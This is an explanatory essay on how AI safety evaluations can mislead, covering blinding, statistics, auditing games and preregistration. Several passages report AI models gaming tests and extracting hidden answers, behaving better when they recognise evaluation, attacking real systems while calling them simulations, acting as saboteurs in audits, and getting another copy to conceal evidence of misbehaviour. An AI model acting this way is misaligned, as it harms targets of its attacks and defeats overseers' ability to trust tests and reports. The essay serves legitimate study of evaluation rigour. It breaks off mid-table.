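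According to a LIGO (2017) presentation, the possibility that the signal was fake gave optimists and sceptics alike a reason to doubt what they already believed about it. The exercise also exposed an unplanned mistake. The analysts had located the signal in the wrong part of the sky and misidentified one of the merging objects because of two bugs in the software that created the fake. But the exercise tested only one strong signal of a familiar type, and LIGO warned that the first real detection might look nothing like it.

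### A baseline without the model

Safety cases often claim that a model gives a novice little help with something dangerous. Testing this requires a control group of novices who work without the model.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

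The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people in either group finished that the data are consistent with both a large reduction in success and a more than twofold increase.

The control group matters most for interpreting the results of individual tasks. Among people with the models, 68.8 per cent learned to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, but so did 55.3 per cent of the control group, far more than the researchers had expected. Without the control group, the first figure would suggest that the models had given novices a worrying skill. A developer that tests only people using its model can't tell how much of their success is due to the model. It could also underestimate the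 model's effect, since a low success rate may still be much higher than the rate without the model.

The researchers also blinded almost everyone who could influence the result. Two coordinators knew who was in which group and collected the samples, but they mixed the groups' samples together before handing them over and took no part in assessing them. After the study ended, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success in one task. Such a late change would normally be suspicious, but the people analysing the data did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen it to favour one side.

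Blinding the participants was impossible because they knew whether they had access to the AI models. Over the eight weeks, people without the models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people with access became less convinced. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, which suggests that disappointment did not make one group try less.

Blinding also does not stop people from choosing which result to emphasise. People with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so a company and its critic could each quote an accurate finding from the same trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had only four hours of training with the models, 40 per cent of those with the models never uploaded an image for analysis, and the models date from mid-2025.

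### Graders who do not know which model they score

A developer can blind its graders fairly easily by removing the models' names from the answers, shuffling the new model's answers together with an older model's, and giving the key to someone who does no grading. Graders may still recognise a model by its style, so the developer should ask them to guess which model wrote each answer. If they do better than chance, the blinding has partly failed.

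Context can bias a grader as much as a name can. Anthropic found an example while investigating four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly concluded that the network it was attacking was a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the same model each piece of evidence without the context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

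The copies had the same abilities as the original, but no half-finished task that depended on the answer. Anthropic calls the original's behaviour biased reasoning, and it resembles motivated reasoning in people, though nobody has shown that the causes are the same. The bias also spread to an automated monitor Anthropic tested, which read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that the network was simulated. A grader who judges what a model did before reading its explanation has some protection against this. But some actions make no sense without their context, so a second reading is still necessary.

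### Planting faults for auditors to find

When an auditor examines a model and finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound or the audit may be weak. Auditing games distinguish these cases roughly as LIGO did. One team trains a model to have a known fault, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Anthropic's later *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the method to models that deliberately underperform.

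In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a short version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions as controls. An automated tool called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

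Bowman identified all five models correctly. Coin tosses would get all five right only once in 32 attempts on average, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but five models are too few to estimate how often the audit would fail. The test needed the harmless models because an auditor who calls every model a saboteur will never miss one. They also made the judgement hard, since both behaved badly often enough to worry Bowman, who gave each up to a 50 per cent chance of being a saboteur.

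The automated tool alone would have caught only one of the three. It flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but lost them when it averaged scores and wrote summaries across thousands of conversations. Bowman found them by reading the worst-scoring conversations. A safety case that reports only average scores could hide the same kind of evidence, even if nobody left anything out on purpose.

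Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, which made the task easier than a real audit might be. The planted fault was also one Anthropic had already thought of. In the cybersecurity incidents, models pursued an assigned task recklessly but showed no sign of wanting to sabotage anyone, and Anthropic says its audits before release did not warn it of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Because people can only plant faults they have thought of, an audit's success at finding planted faults measures how well it finds faults of those kinds.

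### When the subject recognises the test

An AI model, unlike a wound dressing in a trial, may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. This is called evaluation awareness, and the closest medical comparison is patients who know which treatment they are getting.

Unblinded patients seem to distort results more than unblinded assessors do. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which unblinded patients exaggerated the outcomes they reported by 0.56 standard deviations, over twice the figure for assessors. Side effects are a closer parallel to safety testing. In an analysis that left out trials with no harmful events, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that the estimated odds ratio for harm was about 36 per cent lower in trials with unblinded participants. Blinding assessors made no difference on average. If this carries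 over to AI, hiding a model's name from graders will do little about the larger bias, which comes from the subjects being tested.

The comparison with patients also understates the problem. In a drug trial both groups know they are being watched, so the effect of being watched largely cancels in the comparison. A safety evaluation has no unwatched group. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real conversations of a given type, but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 29 per cent of tests, the evaluation will show misbehaviour in about 1.4 per cent of them. If its successor behaves just as badly in real conversations but recognises 95 per cent of tests, the evaluation will show 0.1 per cent, and the developer will see a large improvement that has not happened.

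This example assumes perfect behaviour, but its 29 per cent figure comes from a real measurement. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside writer's summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an analysis of the model's internal activity found signs that it suspected a test in about 29 per cent of conversations in the main set of behavioural tests. Developers more often count the times a model says it is being tested. In one account of its audits, Anthropic chose its main examples from conversations where the model did not say this, but conceded that doing so was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results.

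A drug trial deals with this by using a placebo that looks like the drug. Evaluators can try to make tests look like ordinary use, and Anthropic added measures for this to version 2.0 of Petri in January 2026. But the cybersecurity incidents show that it is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test. Those models attacked real systems, and two of them did so while describing the systems as simulated. A model that treats anything unusual as a test may behave worse in reality, so teaching it to suspect tests more or less often does not by itself make it safe.

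It also complicates attempts to reproduce the incidents. In a simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took the action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about interpreting the lower figure.

Unlike doctors, evaluators of AI can return their subject to an earlier moment, change one piece of evidence and see whether it acts differently, so that the subject serves as its own control. Anthropic did this with the records of the incidents. When Anthropic made the signs of a real network clearer, Claude Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues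 that the model had no authorisation.

These experiments helped overturn Anthropic's first, more comfortable explanation, which was that the incidents were closer to operational failures. Anthropic had based this on the models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on those statements.

### Choices for the evaluator

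An evaluator has to make most of the following choices before testing starts.

| Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| What to compare the model with | The safety case gives a success rate for people using the model and none for people working without it. |
| How to assign people to groups | Staff could change the assignments, or many more people dropped out of one group than the other. |
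| What graders may know | Graders can guess which model wrote an answer more often than chance allows. |
| When analysts see the total score | Nearly all the corrections made after they saw it move the score in the direction the developer wanted. |
| Which faults to plant | Every planted fault is of a kind the auditors already look for, or there were no harmless models that they could wrongly accuse. |
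| How to check for evaluation awareness | The only check is whether the model said that it was being tested. |
| How realistic to make the test | The model behaves worse as the test becomes more like ordinary use, but the safety case relies on the less realistic version. |
| Where the result applies | The safety case uses a trial of older models or barely trained users to rule out the worst that a current model could do. |

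## Statistical testing and what a clean result shows

Control groups and blinding remove bias from a comparison, but not luck. The two groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues finished only one success apart, and a repeat with new volunteers could easily have put the other group ahead. Researchers use statistical tests to judge how much of a result luck could explain. Scientists mostly use these tests when they hope to find an effect. The tests protect much less against wishful thinking when someone hopes to find no effect, as a developer writing a safety case does.

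### The error that a significance test limits

In a significance test, the researcher assumes there is no effect and calculates how often chance alone would then produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. This frequency is the p-value. If it is below 5 per cent, researchers by convention call the result statistically significant and reject the assumption of no effect.

If a company tests 1,000 useless drugs once each under this rule, about 50 will appear to work. The rule limits false positives to 5 per cent of the cases in which there is nothing to find. It doesn't give the chance that a particular drug works, or limit false negatives, the cases in which a test misses a real effect. A test's power is how often it detects an effect of a given size. Power depends largely on the number of observations, so a study can follow the rule and still be so small that it would miss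 almost any real effect.

The limit also holds only for a single planned analysis. Someone who runs 14 independent tests on useless drugs has a slightly better than even chance of at least one significant result.

### How flexible choices break the limit

Researchers often use researcher degrees of freedom, such as the choice to recruit more people or discard some measurements after a first look at the data. This is more common than running 14 tests and hiding 13 of them, which few researchers do. The term comes from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which reviewed about 30 articles in one journal to see how psychologists treated implausibly quick reaction times. Some discarded anything under 100 milliseconds, while others used a cutoff of 150, 200 or 300. None of these cutoffs is wrong, so a researcher who hopes for a particular result can pick the one that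 produces it and sincerely believe it was the best choice.

Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments on random numbers, so every effect they found was false. The basic experiment compared two groups of 20, with a significance threshold of 5 per cent. When the simulated researcher could choose between two related outcomes or their average, 9.5 per cent of experiments gave a significant result. The rate was 7.7 per cent when the researcher could add ten people to each group after a non-significant first test, 11.7 per cent with the option of adjusting for gender, and 12.6 per cent with the option of dropping one of three conditions. With all four options combined, it was 60.7 per cent, and still 21.5 per cent at a threshold of 1 per cent.

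"False-Positive Psychology" also reports an absurd result with real people. In the short version of the report, 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.04. Every statement in the short version was true, but the full version discloses that the researchers had tested 34 students with three songs, asked a dozen questions and checked the results after roughly every ten students. The difference was significant only after they adjusted for the age of the students' fathers; without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

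Simmons and colleagues propose disclosure as the remedy. Researchers should decide when they will stop collecting data before they start, and should list every measure and condition. If they exclude observations or adjust for something, they should also report the result without that change. An author who wanted to hide an inconvenient choice would then have to write something false, which most researchers will not do. Simmons and colleagues rejected switching to Bayesian statistics as a solution because it adds choices of its own, such as what to believe before seeing the data. Their rules don't cover unpublished studies. Preregistration, which fixes the analysis in advance, is a stronger measure than disclosing it afterwards.

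Scientists who can choose when to stop collecting data are tempted to stop once a difference becomes significant. A safety team has the same choice but hopes to find no significant difference, so it is tempted to stop while the difference is still not significant.

### Honest analysts also disagree

Analysts can reach different answers from the same data even when nobody is hoping for a particular result. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 footballers and the referees they had met, and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds for the darkest-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant relationship and nine did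 not.

The teams knew that others would see their work, and none needed a significant result to get it published. They made different reasonable decisions, and used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither their prior beliefs, their statistical expertise, nor peer ratings of their methods clearly explained the spread in their results. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that preregistration would not have removed this spread, since each team could have registered its own defensible plan.

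Part of the trouble was probably that the question was vague. It could mean whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards, for whatever reason, or whether referees treat otherwise identical players differently, which requires adjusting for position on the field and much else. The question "Does this model help people carry out cyber-attacks?" is at least as vague.

A single contentious dataset might also exaggerate the problem. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) therefore covered 100 published studies, with at least five analysts re-examining one claim from each. Of 504 reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. But only 34 per cent of the effect sizes that could be compared fell within 0.05 standard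 deviations of the original. The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects than the original studies, which could reflect bias in either group of analysts. On this evidence, a new analyst is more likely to reproduce the direction of a finding than its size. A safety case often depends on size, because the developer has to show that a score is below some limit.

### Why a weak test helps the developer

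A drug company that runs too small a trial usually harms itself, since chance may hide the benefit it wants to show. Anyone hoping to find an effect therefore has a reason to make the test sensitive. An AI developer hoping to find no danger has the opposite incentive, because too few tasks, careless grading and half-hearted prompting all make a result of "no significant difference" more likely.

Suppose an old model solves 40 per cent of hacking tasks of a certain kind, and its successor would solve 50 per cent. If the developer gives each model its own random sample of 100 tasks and applies the usual significance test, it will detect the increase only about 30 per cent of the time. With 20 tasks each, that falls to about 10 per cent. A developer that tests fewer tasks can therefore more often report, truthfully, that it found no significant increase.

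Now suppose that the old model solves exactly 40 of its 100 tasks and the new one solves 50. The p-value is about 0.15, so the difference is not significant. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 24, so the data are consistent both with the models being equally capable and with the new one being far more capable. A safety case that reports only the first possibility offers false reassurance, which means it suggests a system is safe when it is not.

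### Reversing the burden of proof

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a cheaper or gentler drug works about as well as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the new drug is worse by more than a stated margin, and they need enough evidence to reject that assumption. An equivalence test requires them to rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. Safety cases usually need only a non-inferiority test, since it is fine for a new model to be less dangerous than the old one.

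With a margin of 5 points, the hacking example fails because the interval reaches 24 points. If both models really solved 40 per cent of tasks, the developer would need about 1,500 tasks per model for an 80 per cent chance of passing. With fewer tasks, the developer would be less likely to pass.

The same reversal works for a fixed limit. In the earlier sketch of a safety case for cyber-attacks, the model had to score below 50 on 100 tasks, and it scored 45. If those tasks represent a larger class of similar tasks, a model that could solve exactly half of that class would score 45 or lower about 18 per cent of the time. To show at the usual 95 per cent level that the true rate is below half, the developer needs a score of 41 or lower, so the case that passed with 45 fails this test.

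Developers already make claims of this type. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. That sentence gives no margin, so a reader can't tell how large an increase would have contradicted it.

Choosing the margin is the weak point of the method. A developer that picks it after seeing the scores gains one more researcher degree of freedom, and a margin that is too wide lets a dangerous model pass. Small allowances also add up across releases. If each model may be up to 5 points more capable than the one before, four releases can add 20 points without a failed test. Comparing every new model with the same earlier model prevents this drift.

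Sloppy work can still help the developer in a non-inferiority test, because bad grading and poor prompting blur the difference between two models and make them look equivalent. One check is to include a third model that everyone agrees is more capable than the old one. If the test cannot distinguish those two, its failure to find a difference between the old and new models is very weak evidence that they are equivalent.

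### How much a run without failures supports

Many safety tests count failures, and the best possible result is zero. If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, it will complete n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest failure rate that remains reasonably plausible after a clean run. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

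Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Supporting a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handles a million conversations a day would still have 100 failures a day. The target in the earlier safety case was a chance of catastrophe below one in ten million a year. Demonstrating that directly would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe, which is why developers base safety cases on what a model can do.

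The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble deployment. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten scenarios, each reworded 30 times. If rewording hardly changes what the model does, the developer has effectively run closer to ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent. Readers cannot tell this from a report that gives only the total of 300.

Showing that the trials resemble deployment is harder. Real users do things that testers did not imagine, and some deliberately search for failures, so a failure rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. A model that recognises tests may also behave better in all 300 trials than it does in deployment. Retraining can make the sample unrepresentative too. If a team retrains the model on every prompt that made it fail and then reruns those prompts, zero failures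 shows only that the repairs worked on those prompts. The team needs new prompts to learn how the model responds to others.

### What one clean result is worth

Someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know how likely it is to be dangerous, given the test result. A p-value or an upper bound alone doesn't give that probability. Calculating it with Bayes' rule also requires the probability of danger before the test and the share of dangerous models that the test would detect.

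Suppose a model has a 20 per cent prior probability of being dangerous, and a test detects 60 per cent of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The table shows how many of each could produce the evidence in a safety case.

| Evidence in the safety case | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
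| None yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One clean result from one test | 80 | 800 | 9.1% |
| Clean results from three independent tests | 13 | 800 | 1.6% |
| One clean result picked from three attempts | 157 | 800 | 16.4% |

One clean result roughly halves the probability that the system is dangerous, and three independent clean results reduce it to nearly zero. But if the developer tests three times and reports a clean result whenever at least one test comes back clean, the reader learns almost nothing from the report. A reader who doesn't know about the other tests will believe the probability of danger is 9.1 per cent.

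In the last row, 144 of the 157 dangerous models set off the alarm at least once in a run that the safety case left out. False alarms never happen in this example, so any one of those alarms would have shown that the model was dangerous. The people who left out these runs could have done so without lying. They may have decided that the first run had a faulty setup and that the second used an outdated prompt, then accepted the third because it looked right, much as Ditto and Lopez's volunteers blamed a bad test result on their recent habits. Real tests do raise false alarms, so a team can plausibly dismiss a true alarm as a false one.

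The figure of 1.6 per cent depends heavily on the test's errors being independent from one run to the next. If the test misses some dangerous models because it omits the kind of task that would expose them, it will miss the same models on every repeat. Three clean results would then leave the probability at 9.1 per cent. A different test, preferably designed by different people, is more informative than a repeat, although two teams can overlook the same kind of task.

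The detection rate also matters. If the test caught only 10 per cent of dangerous models, a clean result would lower the probability from 20 to 18.4 per cent. If a safety case reports a clean result without estimating this rate, readers cannot judge how strong the evidence is. Auditing games with planted faults can be used to estimate the rate, at least for faults like the planted ones.

Readers will disagree about the prior. Someone who initially gave the model a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous would still put the chance at 29 per cent after one clean result. But readers with different priors can agree that the result multiplies the odds of danger by 0.4, so a developer can usefully report that number without settling which prior is right.

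### Weak elicitation

More or better-chosen trials would reduce the errors described so far. But if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, a problem called weak elicitation, more trials of the same kind will not reveal the error.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a public test, CyberSecEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on a single attempt, and all of them when it had several. If the original testers had run ten times as many tasks, they would have obtained a narrower interval around 5 per cent, and so more confidence in a figure that understated what the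 model could do.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound, because a model that fails a task may still be able to do it if prompted differently or given better tools. An inability argument needs an upper bound. The earlier sketch allowed 15 points for a year of better prompting and tools, but GPT-4 Turbo gained 66 points from scaffolding alone.

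They do allow an exception for misuse by people. In that case, evaluators need only bring out more of the model's ability than an attacker could, and they may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. Evaluators could plausibly outdo an amateur, but perhaps not a government, and they lose much of their advantage if somebody steals the model. The exception does not apply to a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no tester found or deliberately perform badly in the test.

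GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and Barnett and Thiergart think it may become easier to bring out the abilities of newer models, which developers train to work with tools from the start, though they call this very uncertain. A developer can get some evidence about a model's limit by recording how its score changes as the team puts in more effort. If the score was still rising when the team stopped, the final score doesn't show the limit. A score that stayed flat through several different approaches is more reassuring, though a new approach could still raise it.

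### Three answers for one model

When several analyses are defensible, researchers can run them all and publish all the results, a method called multiverse analysis. Silberzahn and colleagues recommend it to researchers who cannot recruit dozens of teams, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows on a small scale what this can add.

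To measure a model's time horizon, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of a set of software tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore published results under three methods of scoring the attempts in which it detected cheating.

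| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves METR without data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. The standard method gives the most reassuring result, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR had used that method for earlier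 models, so it did not choose it to suit this one. Still, readers who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would not have known how much it depended on the choice of method.

The interval alone would not have shown how much the estimate depended on the scoring method, because an error bar like this covers random variation in tasks and attempts and assumes that the scoring method is right. Under the standard method, the interval's upper end was 40 hours, well below both of the other estimates, because the choice of scoring method mattered more than the random variation.

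METR currently publishes such intervals with its time horizons, and they are often wide. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The strongest models are the hardest to measure because long tasks are scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Although the single best estimate is easier to quote, a safety case that relies on a model being weak should use the top of the interval, since that is the highest ability the data leave plausible.

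METR did not call any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the threshold OpenAI calls Critical for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than a direct measurement, because the trend is least useful for a model that departs from it and OpenAI has an interest in the scores it supplies.

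OpenAI had also told METR about incidents it found while monitoring its own internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from this, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer such problems, since they might have learned to evade detection. In the Bayesian example, this would mean a lower detection rate, making a clean result weaker evidence than before. METR adds that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether this has happened, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

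## Preregistration and thresholds fixed in advance

METR could show that it had not picked its scoring method to suit GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had scored earlier models the same way. Few researchers have a record like that, but they can create one by preregistering their study. Before seeing any data, they deposit a dated statement of their hypothesis, method and analysis, which readers can later compare with the published paper.

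### What goes into the record

In a useful preregistration, the researcher states what she expects to find, how many observations she will collect, what she will measure, which observations she will discard, which statistical test she will run and what result would count against her hypothesis. She also separates confirmatory analyses, which test a hypothesis she already holds, from exploratory ones, in which she looks for new hypotheses in the data. The surgeon with the new dressing would name healing at four weeks as her main outcome before treating anyone. She could still report healing at six weeks, but readers would know she had not planned to rely on it.

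According to Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), medical researchers mostly preregister studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, a United States government register that opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. Psychologists and economists tend to use OSF Registries or a simpler service called AsPredicted. A register dates each entry and keeps the original, so an author can add to a plan but can't quietly replace it. If the plan is sensitive, a third party can hold it in escrow and release it later.

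Plans often have to change, for instance because too few patients volunteer. The researcher should then leave the original plan in place and add a dated note saying what she changed, why, and whether she had seen any data by then. Where possible, she should also report the result the original plan would have given. CONSORT, a widely used set of guidelines for reporting medical trials, allows authors to change their outcomes if they declare and explain the change.

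In a registered report, reviewers read the introduction and method before the results exist, and may ask for more participants or a better control group while the authors can still change the experiment. The editor then accepts the paper in principle, and the journal publishes it whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. This removes much of the authors' reason to want a particular result, whereas ordinary preregistration only makes it harder for them to act on that preference.

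### Whether it changes results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which had been registered in advance, two did. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so nearly half might have reported a success if their investigators could have chosen the main outcome after seeing the results.

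Registration began for all of these trials at about the same time, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin give evidence against some other explanations. Later trials were about as likely as earlier ones to compare the drug with a placebo, so tougher comparisons do not explain the fall in positive results. Companies supported nearly all the later trials, but that should have made positive results more common. However, ordinary care may have improved, leaving less room for new drugs to show a benefit.

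Early and later trials also tended to measure different outcomes, which may explain part of the fall in the success rate. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing heart attacks. All but four of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events. But this can't explain the whole fall, because about half of the early trials that counted such events succeeded, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

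Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports from the same period. The results supported it in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. Psychologists would have to be extraordinarily good at predicting results to be right 96 per cent of the time. Vaccaro cites a project that repeated published psychology experiments. In that project, 97 per cent of the original experiments had reported a significant result, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did.

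This comparison does not prove causation either, because the researchers chose which format to use. Registered reports often repeat experiments whose results were already in doubt, and a psychologist with a long-shot hypothesis has more reason to want guaranteed publication. The format also combines a fixed plan, early review and publication whatever the result, and nobody can tell from these figures which matters most. Ordinary preregistration may achieve much less. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. They did not find that the preregistered studies reported fewer positive results, though they did find that those studies tended to have larger samples.

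One possible reason is that hardly anyone compares the paper with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. In 58 of them, the researchers left out a planned outcome, added one without saying so, or departed from the plan in some other undeclared way. That count includes minor lapses. Researchers correctly reported 76 per cent of their planned main outcomes but only 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and they added an average of more than five undeclared outcomes per trial. These figures don't show how often the changes made a treatment look better.

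Goldacre and colleagues then sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published none. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT. Registration allowed anyone to find these discrepancies, but checking a single trial took one to seven hours, and the journals had not assigned anyone to do it.

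### Objections to preregistration

Preregistration does not improve a weak theory. A researcher can register a trivial hypothesis, test it exactly as planned and learn almost nothing. Preregistration has a narrower purpose than improving theories, though having to write down what would refute a theory may expose one that nothing could refute. Reviewers of a registered report can also reject a pointless study before anyone spends money on it.

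Researchers can also write vague plans or fail to follow their plans. A plan to "compare the groups using standard methods" leaves nearly every choice open. A form with specific questions helps make plans more precise, and having a named person compare the paper with the plan helps ensure that researchers follow it.

Even advocates of preregistration can misreport what they preregistered. Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported that laboratories using rigorous practices, including preregistration, could replicate most of their new findings. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. The researchers had stated that they preregistered their analyses, but their plan did not cover the analysis behind the paper's main claim. They had originally set out to study whether effects shrink as laboratories repeat an experiment. They accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong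 but disputed the journal's other criticisms. The case shows that readers shouldn't take the word "preregistered" on trust, and that the record is valuable because it let critics compare the plan with the paper.

A third worry is that researchers who must follow a plan will stop exploring. Vaccaro replies that they can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory, and that a surprise carries more weight once a preregistered follow-up has confirmed it. In safety testing, the rule for unplanned results should depend on what they show. If a tester finds dangerous behaviour that nobody planned to look for, the developer should take it seriously at once, because waiting for a follow-up could lead to harm. The developer can wait for a new test before relying on an unplanned result that makes the model look safe.

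### Capability thresholds as predictions

A capability threshold resembles a preregistration because a developer sets it before having the model in question. The developer predicts that serious danger begins at about that level of ability and promises to respond when a model reaches it. New evidence can justify changing the prediction, but the promise is worth little unless the developer keeps it even when doing so is against its interests.

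Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a log of its changes since 2023, so outsiders can check how closely it has resembled preregistration. At first, Anthropic fixed its tests as well as its thresholds, specified how much computing to use in eliciting a model's capabilities, and required a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. In October 2024 it replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These difficulties are real, but a scientist would deal with them by registering each test shortly before running it.

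The company has also published something close to a log of deviations. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists four ways the company fell short during the first year. It finished a round of tests three days late, changed the tasks in its autonomy tests, left out some basic elicitation techniques, and in one area did not design its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk minimal each time. It then loosened or reworded the rule in three cases and began tracking gaps in elicitation for the other. Anthropic disclosed the lapses candidly, but it decided by itself that they were harmless and that the rules should change.

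Anthropic also keeps the record of its own policy. Its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some directors. The company need not publish a new version until the day it takes effect. Still, it keeps old versions online and explains its changes, which is more than many researchers did in the trials that the COMPare project checked.

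CONSORT would allow changes declared in this way. But Goldacre and colleagues compared each paper with the last plan made before the trial began. By that standard, a model should be judged against the threshold in force before Anthropic began testing it.

### How the threshold for AI research changed

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated AI research, which matters because faster research could make every other danger arrive sooner. The table summarises the main changes the company describes.

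| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
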